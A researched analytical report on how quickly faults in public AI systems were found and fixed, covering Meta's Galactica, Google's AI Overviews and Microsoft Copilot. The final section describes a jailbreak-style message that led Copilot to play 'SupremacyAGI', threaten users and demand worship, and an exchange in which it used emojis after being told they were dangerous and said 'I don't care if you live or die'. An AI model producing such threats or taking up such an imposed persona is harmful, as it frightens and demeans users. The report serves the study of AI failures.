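The critics also thought the problem was already known. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the behaviour "entirely predictable". In a post that The Algorithmic Bridge collected, she mocked Meta for offering access to all of humanity's knowledge while warning people that the system made things up. Eight months earlier, she and a colleague had published an argument against using language models as search engines.

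So the first public reports were objections to a known fault. The model didn't change between Tuesday and Thursday, but over those two days more scientists tried it and published their results, well-known researchers joined in, and the press began to cover the dispute. As far as outsiders can tell, it took that long for the criticism to become damaging enough that Meta preferred to withdraw the demo.

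Meta may have discovered problems after the launch that its tests had not shown. Users reported racist answers as well as inaccurate ones. One answer about linguistic prejudice denied that Black people had a language of their own. The filters also blocked legitimate research subjects. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, found that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, though the demo would write about bears in space. Taylor told Lambert that the team had added a block list to prevent offensive output, and that the list itself caused a backlash.

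The case of ChatGPT suggests that Meta's decision depended a good deal on things other than Galactica's confident false answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, 13 days after Meta's notice. It also gave confident false answers, as OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement. ChatGPT drew the same complaints but stayed online and, by an estimate that VentureBeat repeats, had 100 million monthly users within two months. The comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation and did not present it as an authority on science.

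### False science, or misuse of a demo?

The critics worried mainly about what would happen after Galactica's text left the website. Black expected it to slip into real submissions, where reviewers would struggle to recognise it because it was grammatical and sounded authoritative. He also expected Pumarola and Alldieck to be cited for papers they had never written, and later authors to copy those citations. Black feared an era of "deep scientific fakes". Gary Marcus, who judged 85% of a Galactica article about himself to be false, predicted a huge increase in misinformation, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022).

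LeCun thought the critics had misunderstood the demo's purpose. He compared Galactica to a car's driving assistant, which helps a driver who remains in charge. In his view, scientists would still supply the new ideas in their papers, even if a program helped write them. After Meta paused the demo, he posted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He told CNET that the team had removed the demo because the "vitriol on Twitter" had left them distraught.

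The charge of misuse is partly fair, but it doesn't cover the more serious examples. It fits the prompt about the medical uses of Bigfoot, and Taylor later said that some people had used prompts maliciously. Black, however, asked about his own research area and Commelin about mathematics, which is what Meta had invited scientists to do. LeCun had also advertised relevant references on the first day, so asking for them was hardly misuse.

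The driving comparison works best for experts. Galactica's developers could recognise a bad citation it suggested or look it up in a minute. A false reference is one of the easier errors to check, because a search for the title finds nothing. The false version of Fermat's theorem would take a student much longer, and a reader who trusted it would have no particular reason to check.

The critics' forecast was also open to doubt. The Decoder pointed out that people had predicted a flood of fake news when OpenAI introduced GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose model, but none seemed to have arrived, even though similar models had become freely available. It added that researchers without Galactica might turn to ordinary language models, which could be less accurate on scientific subjects. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the withdrawal would achieve little, but they are a weaker argument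 for having launched the demo in that form.

Much of the anger concerned Meta's claims. AI Weirdness argued that Galactica's failures were less of a problem than Meta's promotion of it as a model that worked, and The Next Web complained that Meta marketed it for science without knowing how to stop its hallucinations. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was milder. He imagined such a system had good uses, but thought Meta should have studied users first and been frank about undesirable uses. Ng supported the researchers but would also have liked a fuller assessment before the release.

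In *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, a study in *AI and Society*, Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025) trace the collapse to a mismatch between the model, its promotion and how people used the demo. The website described Galactica as a way to access and manipulate what humanity knows about the universe, while the Galactica paper listed the model's limits. After the pause, Meta's staff described it as a demo and a research project. Three months earlier, Meta had released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that also produced antisemitic stereotypes and false claims about elections. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues argue that its more thorough documentation and more modest claims spared it the same mismatch.

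Their explanation fits the evidence better than hallucination alone, since all these systems hallucinated. But it is hard to test with so few cases, and Meta's poor reputation may have mattered as much as its wording. Ng noted that people distrusted the company. Taylor thought a better model would not have helped, because people still associated Facebook with the 2016 American election.

### What Meta's researchers said later

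The pause notice included thanks for people's feedback but no reason for the pause. A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat that Meta had pulled the demo so that people "were not misled into using it". She said Meta had probably misjudged expectations and had released the model without a guide to responsible use. She also said that Galactica was "absolutely a research project" and that Meta had never intended people to write their papers with it.

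Taylor remembers the intent differently. He told Lambert that the team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor that many scientists use, to provide a "co-pilot for writing papers" that would supply citations on request. But a Meta spokesperson told CNET in 2022 that there were "no product plans". Perhaps the agreement was too preliminary to count as a plan, or the spokesperson didn't know about it. Either way, the public had some reason for the expectation that Pineau considered mistaken, and LeCun's launch post had encouraged it.

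Taylor was harder on the team's preparation than Pineau was. In a first-anniversary statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), Taylor wrote that eight people had built Galactica, about a tenth as many as worked on other large language models at the time. He said the team was "overstretched and lost situational awareness" and released a demo of a base model "without checks". They knew what the criticisms might be, but they assumed good faith and expected four disclaimers about hallucination to be enough, which Taylor conceded "obviously" didn't work.

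He also explained that the team wanted a demo to find out what scientists would ask a language model, because real questions are useful for later training. In the interview he described this as a deliberate gamble by a small group trying to get ahead of OpenAI, which had far more people. They knew the public might not be ready, especially for something with Meta's name on it. He wrote that the questions they got from journalists were mostly from outside the model's field.

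Chartier-Edwards and colleagues note that Meta had frozen hiring in May 2022 and then reorganised its AI division. They also cite a later press report that its Responsible AI team shrank by almost half between 2021 and 2022. That could help explain the missing checks, but nobody has shown that a larger team would have reviewed Galactica or stopped the launch.

The public explanation of the withdrawal may be incomplete. Taylor told Lambert that he was not sure he could talk about why the demo came down, and that people would be astonished if they knew "the true reasons". He may have meant an internal dispute or something else. The criticism very likely contributed, since it came before the withdrawal and LeCun linked the two within hours. Outsiders do not know who made the decision or what prompted it.

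### What the withdrawal left in place

The Galactica models remained available to researchers after Meta took down the demo, according to the pause notice. Meta had published the weights, the files of parameter values that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without Meta's involvement. Meta could therefore shut down only its own website, whereas Microsoft could end public access to Tay by switching off its own program.

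Copies of Galactica spread to other companies' services. Microsoft Azure's *facebook-galactica-125m* lists the smallest version in its model catalogue, with an update from May 2023. Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, a page on a model-sharing platform, still offered the largest version in mid-2026 and showed 701 downloads in a month. The developers kept updating the accompanying code until March 2023, more than three months after Meta paused the demo.

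The withdrawal did make casual use harder. The demo required only a web browser, while the largest model needs a server with several expensive processors. The smaller versions run on ordinary computers but are much less accurate, and the smallest was right only 7.1% of the time on the test of missing citations. Students were probably less likely to come across Galactica after 17 November, which may have been most of what Meta wanted.

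Taking down the website, however, removed some protection for people who had the weights. The demo displayed a warning beside each answer and blocked certain subjects, but a person who runs a downloaded copy can leave out both. The Hugging Face page advises against production use without safeguards and the licence forbids commercial use, but neither technically prevents such use. Even if Meta had fixed the hallucinations, it could not have applied the fix to copies that other people already held.

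When Meta released its next major model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to apply for access. LeCun said this was because of the reaction to Galactica. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan.

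## How did Google's glue-on-pizza answer come to light, and did the repair hold?

When users found absurd answers in AI Overviews, Google patched the product and kept it online. A user of X posted the glue-on-pizza answer on 22 May 2024, eight days after the US launch and almost a year after Google first let volunteers try the feature. Google stopped the answer from appearing, probably within a week. The advice reappeared on 11 June for a differently worded search and was gone again by the next day. Reporters and researchers have kept finding other wrong answers, including some about cancer and liver disease.

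### A year of trials before the launch

In May 2023 Google announced Search Generative Experience, an experimental version of its search engine that put a machine-written summary above the usual links. In the announcement, *Supercharging Search with generative AI*, Google conceded that search "will not always get it right" and promised to limit the kinds of query that would produce a summary. People had to sign up, and the first got access on 25 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google starts opening access to Search Generative Experience* (2023).

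Outsiders reported serious errors during the trial. Lily Ray, who advises companies on how to appear in search results, tried queries that seemed likely to produce bad answers. The summary for "benefits of slavery" listed supposed benefits. Another gave cooking instructions for *Amanita ocreata*, a deadly mushroom, and recommended using enough water to leach out the toxins, although they do not dissolve in water. Gizmodo's *‘Benefits of Slavery:’ Google’s AI Search Gives Ridiculous and Wrong Answers* covered these findings by 22 August, 89 days after the first volunteers gained access. Google stopped showing summaries for some of the queries as soon as the reporter asked for comment.

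By 22 March 2024 Google was also showing the summaries to a small share of US users who had not signed up, according to Search Engine Land's *Google starts testing AI overviews from SGE in main Google search interface*. In April Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post tested the trial version, then nearly 11 months old, and found that it still sometimes made up facts and misread questions. His review, as quoted by beSpacific, includes an answer that equated $8,014 a month with $230.6 million a day.

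Google launched the feature to everyone in the US on 14 May, under the name AI Overviews. Reid (2024), Google's head of search, wrote in the launch post, *Generative AI in Search*, that people had already used it "billions of times" in the trial and that hundreds of millions would have access that week.

| Event | Date | Days from the US launch |
|---|---|---|
| First volunteers get access to the trial | 25 May 2023 | 355 before |
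| Gizmodo reports the mushroom recipe | by 22 August 2023 | 266 before |
| Press reports a test on users who had not signed up | 22 March 2024 | 53 before |
| US launch | 14 May 2024 | 0 |
| A user posts dangerous advice on rattlesnake bites | 19 May 2024 | 5 after |
| A user posts the glue answer | 22 May 2024 | 8 after |
| Fortune and The Verge report the glue answer | 23 May 2024 | 9 after |
| Google describes its repairs | 30 May 2024 | 16 after |
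| The glue advice returns | 11 June 2024 | 28 after |
| Reporters can no longer reproduce it | 12 June 2024 | 29 after |

The glue post got more than 106,000 likes in two days, according to Know Your Meme's *Google Search AI Overviews*. By then, mocking the new feature had become a game with a standard format. Many people attached their screenshots to a post in which Steven Levy, an editor at Wired, had written that AI companies' results "are not tricks". Others shared prompting methods, as 4chan users had done with Tay. *Google's AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza* (Morris, 2024) reproduced one post promising that typing "1000km to" followed by a word would reliably get a funny answer.

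The glue answer was noticed eight days after the launch, 61 days after the March report of wider testing, and 363 days after the trial began. The eight-day figure is right only if the fault was new in May. It may have been, because Google launched with a new search-customised version of its Gemini model, and nobody has produced a glue answer from the trial. Google had also agreed in February to pay Reddit, the discussion site where the glue advice originated, $60 million for its content, although no evidence links that deal to this answer.

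The wider fault was certainly older. The system already had trouble recognising bad advice in August 2023, when it would explain how to cook a deadly mushroom, and outsiders said so publicly nine months before the launch. For that fault, 89 days is a better estimate of how long detection took than eight days, which is how long the public took to find the glue answer.

The response time is less certain. The glue answer was still appearing when The Verge published its article on 23 May. GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up* cites a later report by The Verge that Google was removing embarrassing answers by hand as people posted them. Google gave no date for removing this one, but implied in its post of 30 May that it had dealt with the problem. That puts the response time between one and eight days.

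### How a joke became a recipe

Unlike Galactica, which wrote from what its parameters had stored, AI Overviews first searches the web for pages relevant to the query. A language model then summarizes those pages, with links. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. In the 30 May post on Google's blog, Reid explained that the system shows only information that "top web results" back up, so it generally does not invent things the way other language models might.

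The glue answer met that condition. The user had searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza", which closely matched the title of an 11-year-old Reddit thread, "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily". One person in the thread had recommended "mixing about 1/8 cup of Elmer's glue in with the sauce" and said it would add a unique flavour. The comment had only eight upvotes at the time, according to a Futurism article quoted on downes.ca.

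The model turned this into advice to add about an eighth of a cup of "non-toxic glue" to the sauce for "more tackiness". It kept the quantity and the purpose but dropped the line about flavour, which had helped show that the writer was joking. It also listed the glue among sensible suggestions, such as letting the pizza cool so the cheese would set.

The search found a relevant page and the model summarised it fairly accurately, but the system had no reliable way to tell whether the writer was serious. A person reading the original thread could judge from the tone, the obscene username and the other replies, but almost none of this reached the reader of the summary. Checking an answer against its source guards against invented claims, but doesn't show whether the source was meant as a joke.

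The links made the fault unusually easy to diagnose. On the day the glue answer spread, another X user traced it to the Reddit comment and posted the answer and comment together. Outsiders never established as clearly where most of Tay's offensive lines came from.

Some other errors came from misreading a reliable source. Asked which US presidents had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, AI Overviews listed graduation dates for several, including 2005 for Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845. The university's alumni association had published a list, labelled as humorous, of graduates who shared presidents' names. Proof News' *Lessons From Google’s AI Mistakes* found that this answer lasted a few days. After the Overview disappeared, Google still showed a featured snippet on the subject, which is a passage copied from a web page and displayed above the other results without generative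 AI.

### Rocks and the data void

AI Overviews also repeated satire as advice. When asked "How many rocks should I eat?", it recommended at least one small rock a day, and Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* reproduced advice to eat one to three. The idea came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, but a geological software company had republished the article on its website.

Reid called this a "data void" or "information gap", meaning a subject with little good material on the web. Doctors don't publish advice on how many rocks to eat because nobody needs it. Reid wrote that practically no one had typed the question into Google before the screenshots spread. A search engine still ranks whatever it can find, so a joke can come first when there are almost no serious pages. The joke had also appeared on a geology company's site, which may have led an automated system to treat it as more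 reliable.

An ordinary list of links works fairly well in a data void. Someone who saw the Onion article among the results could open it and recognise the joke, or at least notice that nothing else supported it. In a summary, the same material appears as Google's own answer, and the reader has no easy way to see how little evidence supports it.

The glue answer fits this explanation less well, although press accounts often treated the two as one problem. Plenty of people have written seriously about why cheese slides off pizza, and the most popular reply in that Reddit thread blamed too much sauce. Reid listed the glue separately, as an example of sarcastic material from discussion forums. Google therefore had at least two problems to fix. Some queries had no good sources, and for others the system used a bad source even though good ones existed.

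### What Google changed

Google's first response was to play down the examples. A spokesperson told Morris that they came from "generally very uncommon queries" and did not represent most people's experience. A week later Reid announced "more than a dozen technical improvements" and described a sample of them:

- better detection of nonsensical queries, which should not produce an Overview, and less use of satire and humour
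- less use of forum posts and other user-generated content where it could give misleading advice
- restrictions on queries for which Overviews had not proved helpful
- further limits on when Overviews appear for health queries.

Most of these changes stop an Overview from appearing or exclude some kinds of source, so they don't require the model to get better at recognising jokes. They were quick to apply and probably prevented many bad answers, but their success depended on Google predicting which queries and sources would cause trouble.

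Reid also reported that Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview. Violations were potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against Google's rules, and an answer could be wrong without being any of these. For example, GZERO Media's writer got an AI Overview claiming that dogs had played in the National Football League, which is false but unlikely to hurt anyone.

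The figure also includes only violations that Google found, and it counts unique queries, so a question that a million people ask presumably counts once. Using it to estimate how long a bad answer should take to surface would therefore give only the expected wait for a recognised violation, and ordinary mistakes could be far more common. Reid wrote that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets in Google's tests, but gave no number for either.

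Google also seemed to be showing far fewer Overviews. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, reported that the marketing company BrightEdge estimated a fall from 84% of the searches it sampled to 15%. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that BrightEdge had used a narrow set of queries that did not represent search traffic and that the sample included people who had opted out of Overviews. Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024) gave another estimate, a fall from 27% to 11%. The starting points differ too much for either estimate to be taken as a measure of all searches, but both show a large cut.

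Google's cut in how often AI Overviews appeared was temporary. Companies that track search results found Overviews on about 50% of searches in June 2025 and more than 80% by October 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026). Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis got a much lower figure, 13.7%, from 55,393 searches on trending topics in March and April 2026. The wording of the searches explains part of the gap. Nearly 65% of searches phrased as questions produced an Overview, compared with 9.5% of the rest (WashU, 2026).

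### The return of the glue advice

The glue advice was back on 11 June 2024, 20 days after the first viral post and 12 days after Google described its repairs. Colin McMillen, a developer who once worked at Google, noticed that a search for "how much glue to add to pizza" produced an Overview recommending an eighth of a cup. A reporter got the same answer from the same search, according to The Verge's *Google still recommends glue for your pizza* (2024).

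This time the Overview drew on news coverage of the original mistake. It cited Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, who had made a glue pizza for an article about the error. Google also displayed a featured snippet from The Verge's own report.

Google had not designed its repairs for this case. It had restricted satire and forum posts, but Business Insider is a news outlet, and its article did give the quantity of glue. The new detection of nonsensical queries should perhaps have caught the question, which implies that some amount of glue is right, but evidently it did not.

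Publicity about the original error helped create the conditions for the second one. Before May 2024 the web presumably contained very little about how much glue to put on pizza. Then dozens of outlets ridiculed the answer in articles that contained the words "glue", "pizza" and "1/8 cup" close together. Anyone who now searched for the amount would get those articles, and the model could extract the figure while leaving out that the articles were ridiculing it.

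A system that retrieves pages can use an article about its mistakes as soon as the article enters Google's index. This is simpler and faster than training a new model, which can take months, though The Verge joked that reporters were training the AI by writing about its mistakes.

Roytburg compared the episode to "Google bombing", a prank from the 2000s in which people linked a phrase such as "miserable failure" to a page about George W. Bush until that page became the top result. In 2007, Google changed its ranking system to stop this. The journalists of 2024 produced a similar effect by accident through their reporting, without the coordination the prank required.

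By 12 June neither Fortune nor Android Authority could get an Overview for the query, and 9to5Google concluded that Google had disabled it. The response had taken about a day. However, Android Authority still got a featured snippet with the bad advice at the top of the page, with "an eighth of a cup" highlighted.

### Faked screenshots

Some of the most popular reports in May 2024 were false. Reid complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots" and said AI Overviews had never given the dangerous answers being shared about leaving dogs in cars, smoking during pregnancy, and depression. One screenshot showed an Overview saying it was always safe to leave a dog in a hot car and crediting the Beatles with a song about it. It received more than 51,000 likes in a day. Another, about two invented Star Wars characters, reached 3.7 million views and was probably also a parody, according to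 Know Your Meme.

Screenshots of AI Overviews are easy to fake, and the real answers were strange enough that fakes didn't stand out. Platformer's writer thought the fakes hardly mattered, because nearly any screenshot is believable when a search engine recommends eating rocks. But they matter a good deal when measuring how quickly faults were noticed, because a fake can make a fault seem to have been reported earlier than it was, or suggest a fault that never existed.

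The best way to check a screenshot is to repeat the search, as The Verge did in June. If the same answer appears, the screenshot is probably genuine. If it doesn't, the screenshot may be fake, Google may have removed the answer, or the system may have written a different summary, which it can do even for identical searches a few seconds apart. Google's quick removals protected users but also removed the evidence that outsiders needed to confirm a report.

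Google has records that could settle most of these cases, but it has an interest in the outcome. At first it called some screenshots fake without identifying them, as Pixel Envy's *Google's A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza* noted at the time. Reid's later list of subjects was more useful because people could compare it with what they had seen, but it covered only a few of the examples circulating, and outsiders still had to trust Google's account of them. Google acknowledged the glue answer, so that case doesn't require the same trust.

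### How accurate AI Overviews became

Later evidence suggests that Overviews became more accurate but harder to check. Oumi tested them for The New York Times on 4,326 queries from SimpleQA, a widely used set of factual questions. Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to its Gemini 3 model, according to the Times article, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. The OECD's range of 9–15% wrong answers comes from these tests.

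Over the same period, the share of correct answers whose linked pages did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% (85% × 63%) to about 40% (91% × 44%). A user who clicked the links to verify an answer was less likely to succeed in February than in October, even though the answer was more likely to be right.

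Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not reflect what people search for. It prefers SimpleQA Verified, a smaller set of more carefully checked questions, according to Slashdot's *Testing Suggests Google's AI Overviews Tells Millions of Lies Per Hour* (2026). Oumi also used its own AI to mark the answers, and that AI could make mistakes. These are good reasons not to treat 9% as the error rate for everyday searches, but they cast less doubt on the improvement, because Oumi used the same test both times.

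The Times article also estimated that Google was giving tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, so a 9% error rate would mean roughly 51 million wrong answers an hour. But this assumes that every search produces an Overview. If the share is 13.7%, the Washington University figure, the total would be about 7 million. Both totals far exceed the few dozen errors that became famous in 2024.

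Many of the errors described in the Times article would be easy to miss. AI Overviews said the Bob Marley Museum in Jamaica opened in 1987 instead of 1986. One of the three pages it linked to gave both years, and the other two did not settle the question. People would be unlikely to share a mistake like that for amusement. Google's figure of one content policy violation per 7 million queries could be accurate despite such errors, because a wrong opening date doesn't violate content policy.

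In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Haofei Xu, Umar Iqbal and Jacob Montgomery of Washington University divided the Overviews they collected into 98,020 verifiable claims and compared each with the pages cited. About 11% lacked support or contradicted the source. The cited websites were generally credible, and on average more credible than the ordinary first-page results, so most of these problems probably came from how the system used them.

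People could also still exploit data voids. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, published a blog post ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, with himself first, based on a championship he had made up. A day later, Google named him the top hot-dog-eating tech journalist and cited the championship. Google called most such examples "unrealistic searches", much as it had described the queries in 2024. Its repairs had limited the use of jokes and forum posts in answers, but Germain's page was written as a straightforward article on a subject no one else had covered.

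### Errors in health answers

The most serious errors found since 2024 concern health, and the people who found them were generally looking for them. On 2 January 2026 The Guardian published an investigation for which it ran medical searches and sent the resulting AI Overviews to charities and specialists. One contained advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said following it could leave patients too weak for treatment, according to Search Engine Journal. Another Overview listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer.

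Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the Overviews linked to reputable sources, but it removed some of the Overviews within ten days. *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reported the removals on 12 January. According to The Guardian's *Google removes some of its AI summaries* (2026), they covered two searches about the normal range for liver tests, whose results could have led people with serious liver disease to think they were healthy. As it had with the glue answer, Google switched off Overviews for particular wordings.

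Academic audits give a better idea of how common such problems are. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. When an Overview and a featured snippet appeared on the same page, they gave inconsistent information 33% of the time. Only 11% of Overviews included a medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor. The audit's 33% figure doesn't show which of the two was wrong. But it is hard to reconcile with Google's assurance that both features are about equally accurate, unless both are wrong fairly often or most of the differences are minor.

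In a larger test in September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with marking criteria written by physicians (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). For 2,065 of the Overviews, the criteria named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of those Overviews included at least one of these claims. One Overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

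Overviews did better on emergencies, where 94.9% recommended care with suitable urgency. Most of the marks they lost were for omissions. The questions were longer than typical searches, but Agnoli and colleagues' main conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with shorter ones. An AI model did the marking, though it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

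Agnoli and colleagues also found that the cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the cited statements they could check. In 2024 Reid had described such support as a basic feature of the design. Statements with better support were no more accurate, which led the researchers to suggest that the model might sometimes write an answer first and find links for it afterwards. If so, retrieval followed by summary, which explains the glue answer well, may not describe how every Overview was produced in 2026. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode* that Google published new documentation that November on how its AI search features choose links.

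None of this work establishes how long users had been seeing the health errors. The Guardian published its investigation almost 20 months after the US launch, so its examples could have been nearly that old. They could also have been only a day old, because Google had changed the underlying model and the wording of an Overview can vary from one search to the next. The Eve Appeal, the cancer charity that reviewed the pap test answer, got different summaries when it repeated the same search. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, points out that when such guidance causes harm, no record of it exists outside the platform. Without old copies of the answers, outsiders can't tell when a health error first appeared.

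## How long could Copilot's threatening persona be triggered before it was reported?

Nobody outside Microsoft knows how long users could make Copilot threaten them before they reported it in late February 2024. It may have been a day or more than a year. As with the health errors in AI Overviews, outsiders have no record of how the product would have answered the same message a month or a year earlier. Microsoft's response is easier to time, since the company announced new safeguards within about 29 hours of the earliest precisely dated post.

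### Two exchanges that spread together

Users on Reddit and X were sharing a message that made Copilot call itself SupremacyAGI and demand obedience. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) Its writer politely objected to the chatbot's new name and the legal duty to worship it, and asked to keep talking as equals. Both the name and the duty were invented, but the message presented them as facts.

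Copilot often went along with them. Windows Central's *Meet Microsoft Copilot's "evil twin," SupremacyAGI* reproduces an exchange in which it told the writer Garrison Lovely that it was "your superior and your master" and threatened severe consequences if he disobeyed. In other replies, it cited a "Supremacy Act of 2024" that made worship compulsory, and threatened to hunt people down with drones, robots and cyborgs. Futurism, a technology news site, collected more examples in *Users Say Microsoft's AI Has Alternate Personality as Godlike Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), including a claim to have hacked into every device on the global network. Copilot had no such powers, and Futurism treated the claims as hallucination.

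Another exchange circulated over the same few days, in which a Reddit user told Copilot that seeing emojis would cause seizures because of post-traumatic stress disorder, and that three of them would be fatal. Copilot said it would avoid emojis, but then used one, used another in its apology, and did it again. After the fourth, it said it had been joking, wrote "I don't care if you live or die", and called the user its toy and its slave. The user almost certainly invented the danger, having introduced the exchange as the result of "messing around" with a prompt and included four emojis in the request itself.

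Press accounts sometimes conflated the emoji exchange with SupremacyAGI. Windows Central presented it as another case, while The Daily Dot's *‘I can unleash my army of cyborgs’* (2024), by Mikael Thalen, treated the two separately. The distinction matters because the emoji user had not given Copilot a hostile character to play.

### Why a language model takes up such a role

Microsoft did not explain how the threats arose. The likeliest explanation is an interpretation based on how language models generally work.

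A language model continues the text it is given, including the user's message. When a user calls a chatbot by another name and pleads not to have to worship it, the message reads like science fiction dialogue, and the machine in such a story would probably refuse. Developers also train chatbots to be helpful and truthful, which favours a reply that corrects the name. Either reply is possible, and the result can vary between attempts. Lovely needed a few tries. Mowshowitz (2024), in *The Gemini Incident Continues*, also relayed reports that the message worked reliably within a few retries.

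The model's own words then become part of the text it continues. If a reply opens by claiming to be SupremacyAGI, a threat fits that opening better than an offer of help. The same process could explain the made-up law, since the user had mentioned a legal duty and a law with a name and a year is a natural way to elaborate on one.

Jacob Roach's experiments for the Digital Trends article *‘Take this as a threat’* give this account some support. Roach tried versions of the emoji request 20 or more times in Copilot's Creative mode, an informal setting that used a lot of emojis. When the first paragraph of a reply happened to end with an emoji, the rest turned hostile or, for milder versions of the request, apologetic. When the reply contained no emoji, nothing went wrong and Copilot closed the conversation. Once the model had used an emoji, which the user had said would cause harm, either an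 apology or cruelty would be consistent with the text so far.

One reader of Mowshowitz's essay offered another explanation, blaming the way models handle negation, since a request to avoid emojis also brings them up. That might explain the first emoji, though Roach found that Copilot was surprisingly good at avoiding commas when asked. Roach suspected that mentioning PTSD and seizures also mattered, because the replies were less dark when the request spoke only of "great distress". The trials were informal, and nobody varied one element at a time.

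When Futurism also asked Copilot who SupremacyAGI was, Copilot listed godlike attributes and added that the story was "a playful exploration, not a factual account". The remark fits the role-play interpretation, but a model's description of its own output is poor evidence of how it produced that output.

### When the reports appeared

The first public report of SupremacyAGI was probably a Reddit post, which is hard to date. Windows Central embedded a post from r/bing, a forum about Microsoft's search engine, that invited people to send the prompt and compare results, but did not give the post's date. Unlike X's post IDs, Reddit's do not contain the time of posting. Neowin's *People have found text prompts that turn Microsoft Copilot into the evil* dated a Reddit post to the same week as the press coverage. TweakTown's *Microsoft says its Copilot AI was exploited into demanding humans worship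 it* said, without giving a source, that the prompt had been circulating on Reddit for at least a month.

In the version of the message that Neowin reproduced, the writer complained about the chatbot's new name and asked to keep calling it "Bing". This looks like a joke about Microsoft renaming Bing Chat as Copilot in November 2023. If so, someone wrote the message within the previous three months or so, though the weakness it exploited could be much older.

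A user shared the emoji exchange on X on 26 February, and Lovely and others posted SupremacyAGI's replies there on the 27th. One post that Thalen embedded was made at 09:20 UTC on 27 February, according to the timestamp in its ID.

Futurism then asked Microsoft about the persona. The company replied, "This is an exploit, not a feature", and said it had "implemented additional precautions" and was investigating. The surviving copy of Futurism's article is a repost dated 31 March, but The Daily Dot quoted Microsoft's reply on the morning of 28 February. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) reported a fuller statement that the company gave Bloomberg later that day.

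| Event | Date (times in UTC) |
|---|---|
| Microsoft opens a preview of its Bing chatbot | 7 February 2023 |
| Microsoft renames the chatbot Copilot | November 2023 |
| A user shares the emoji exchange on X | 26 February 2024 |
| Earliest precisely dated X post in the coverage | 27 February 2024, 09:20 |
| Microsoft has told Futurism of new precautions | by 28 February 2024, 14:35 |
| Microsoft has told Bloomberg of stronger filters | by 28 February 2024, 20:21 |

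On these dates, Microsoft acted at most 29 hours and 15 minutes after the post with the decoded ID. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* dates the incident to 26 February, which would make the response time about two and a half days at most. But if TweakTown was right about Reddit, the first public report came at least a month before Microsoft acted, and the company moved quickly only after the posts had spread widely on X and reporters had started asking questions.

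How long the fault took to be detected is far less certain. If the chatbot had been vulnerable to this sort of message since the February 2023 preview, the fault existed for about 385 days before the dated post. If the November 2023 changes introduced it, it existed for roughly three months, and if an update in late February 2024 did, for a few days or less. Microsoft changed the product repeatedly during that year and has not published a version history that would show which is correct.

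Even with a full version history, the time between the vulnerability appearing and being reported would be hard to interpret. Anyone could see Tay's tweets, and a fairly common question produced the glue answer, but SupremacyAGI appeared only after someone thought of an odd message. Copilot could have been vulnerable for a year without threatening anyone in this way, and the delay would then depend mostly on how long it took a user to come up with the joke.

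### Did the patch reach the cause?

Reporters who tried the message soon afterwards mostly failed to reproduce the threats. Futurism said Microsoft had apparently patched the original prompt. IBTimes UK's *Users Report Terrifying Responses from Microsoft's Copilot, Raising Alarm Bells* describes a friendly answer, and Copilot said in reply to a follow-up question that worship was not necessary. By 6 March Copilot was giving a terse reply on the subject and ending the chat, according to DailyAI's *Microsoft’s Copilot goes into God mode and it’s a little scary* (2024).

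A single failed attempt is weak evidence of a patch, because the message had never worked every time. If it succeeded on one try in three, a reporter who tried it once would get an ordinary answer two times out of three even without a patch. The chance of seeing only failures would not fall below 5% until the eighth try, since (2/3)⁸ is about 0.04. Still, the reports and Microsoft's statement together make it fairly likely that the company blocked the original wording.

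In a comment on Mowshowitz's essay, a reader reported getting the same behaviour with a different invented name, and expected more substitutes to work until Microsoft found a broader fix. The comment is undated, so the reader may have tested Copilot before the patch.

Microsoft's explanation of the cause implied that a narrow fix would be enough. The company told Bloomberg that the behaviour was limited to a few prompts that users had "intentionally crafted" to bypass its safeguards, and that people using Copilot normally would not see such replies. It had similarly attributed Tay's behaviour to users who exploited a vulnerability. TweakTown fairly pointed out that an exploit requires a flaw, so Microsoft had in effect conceded that Copilot had one.

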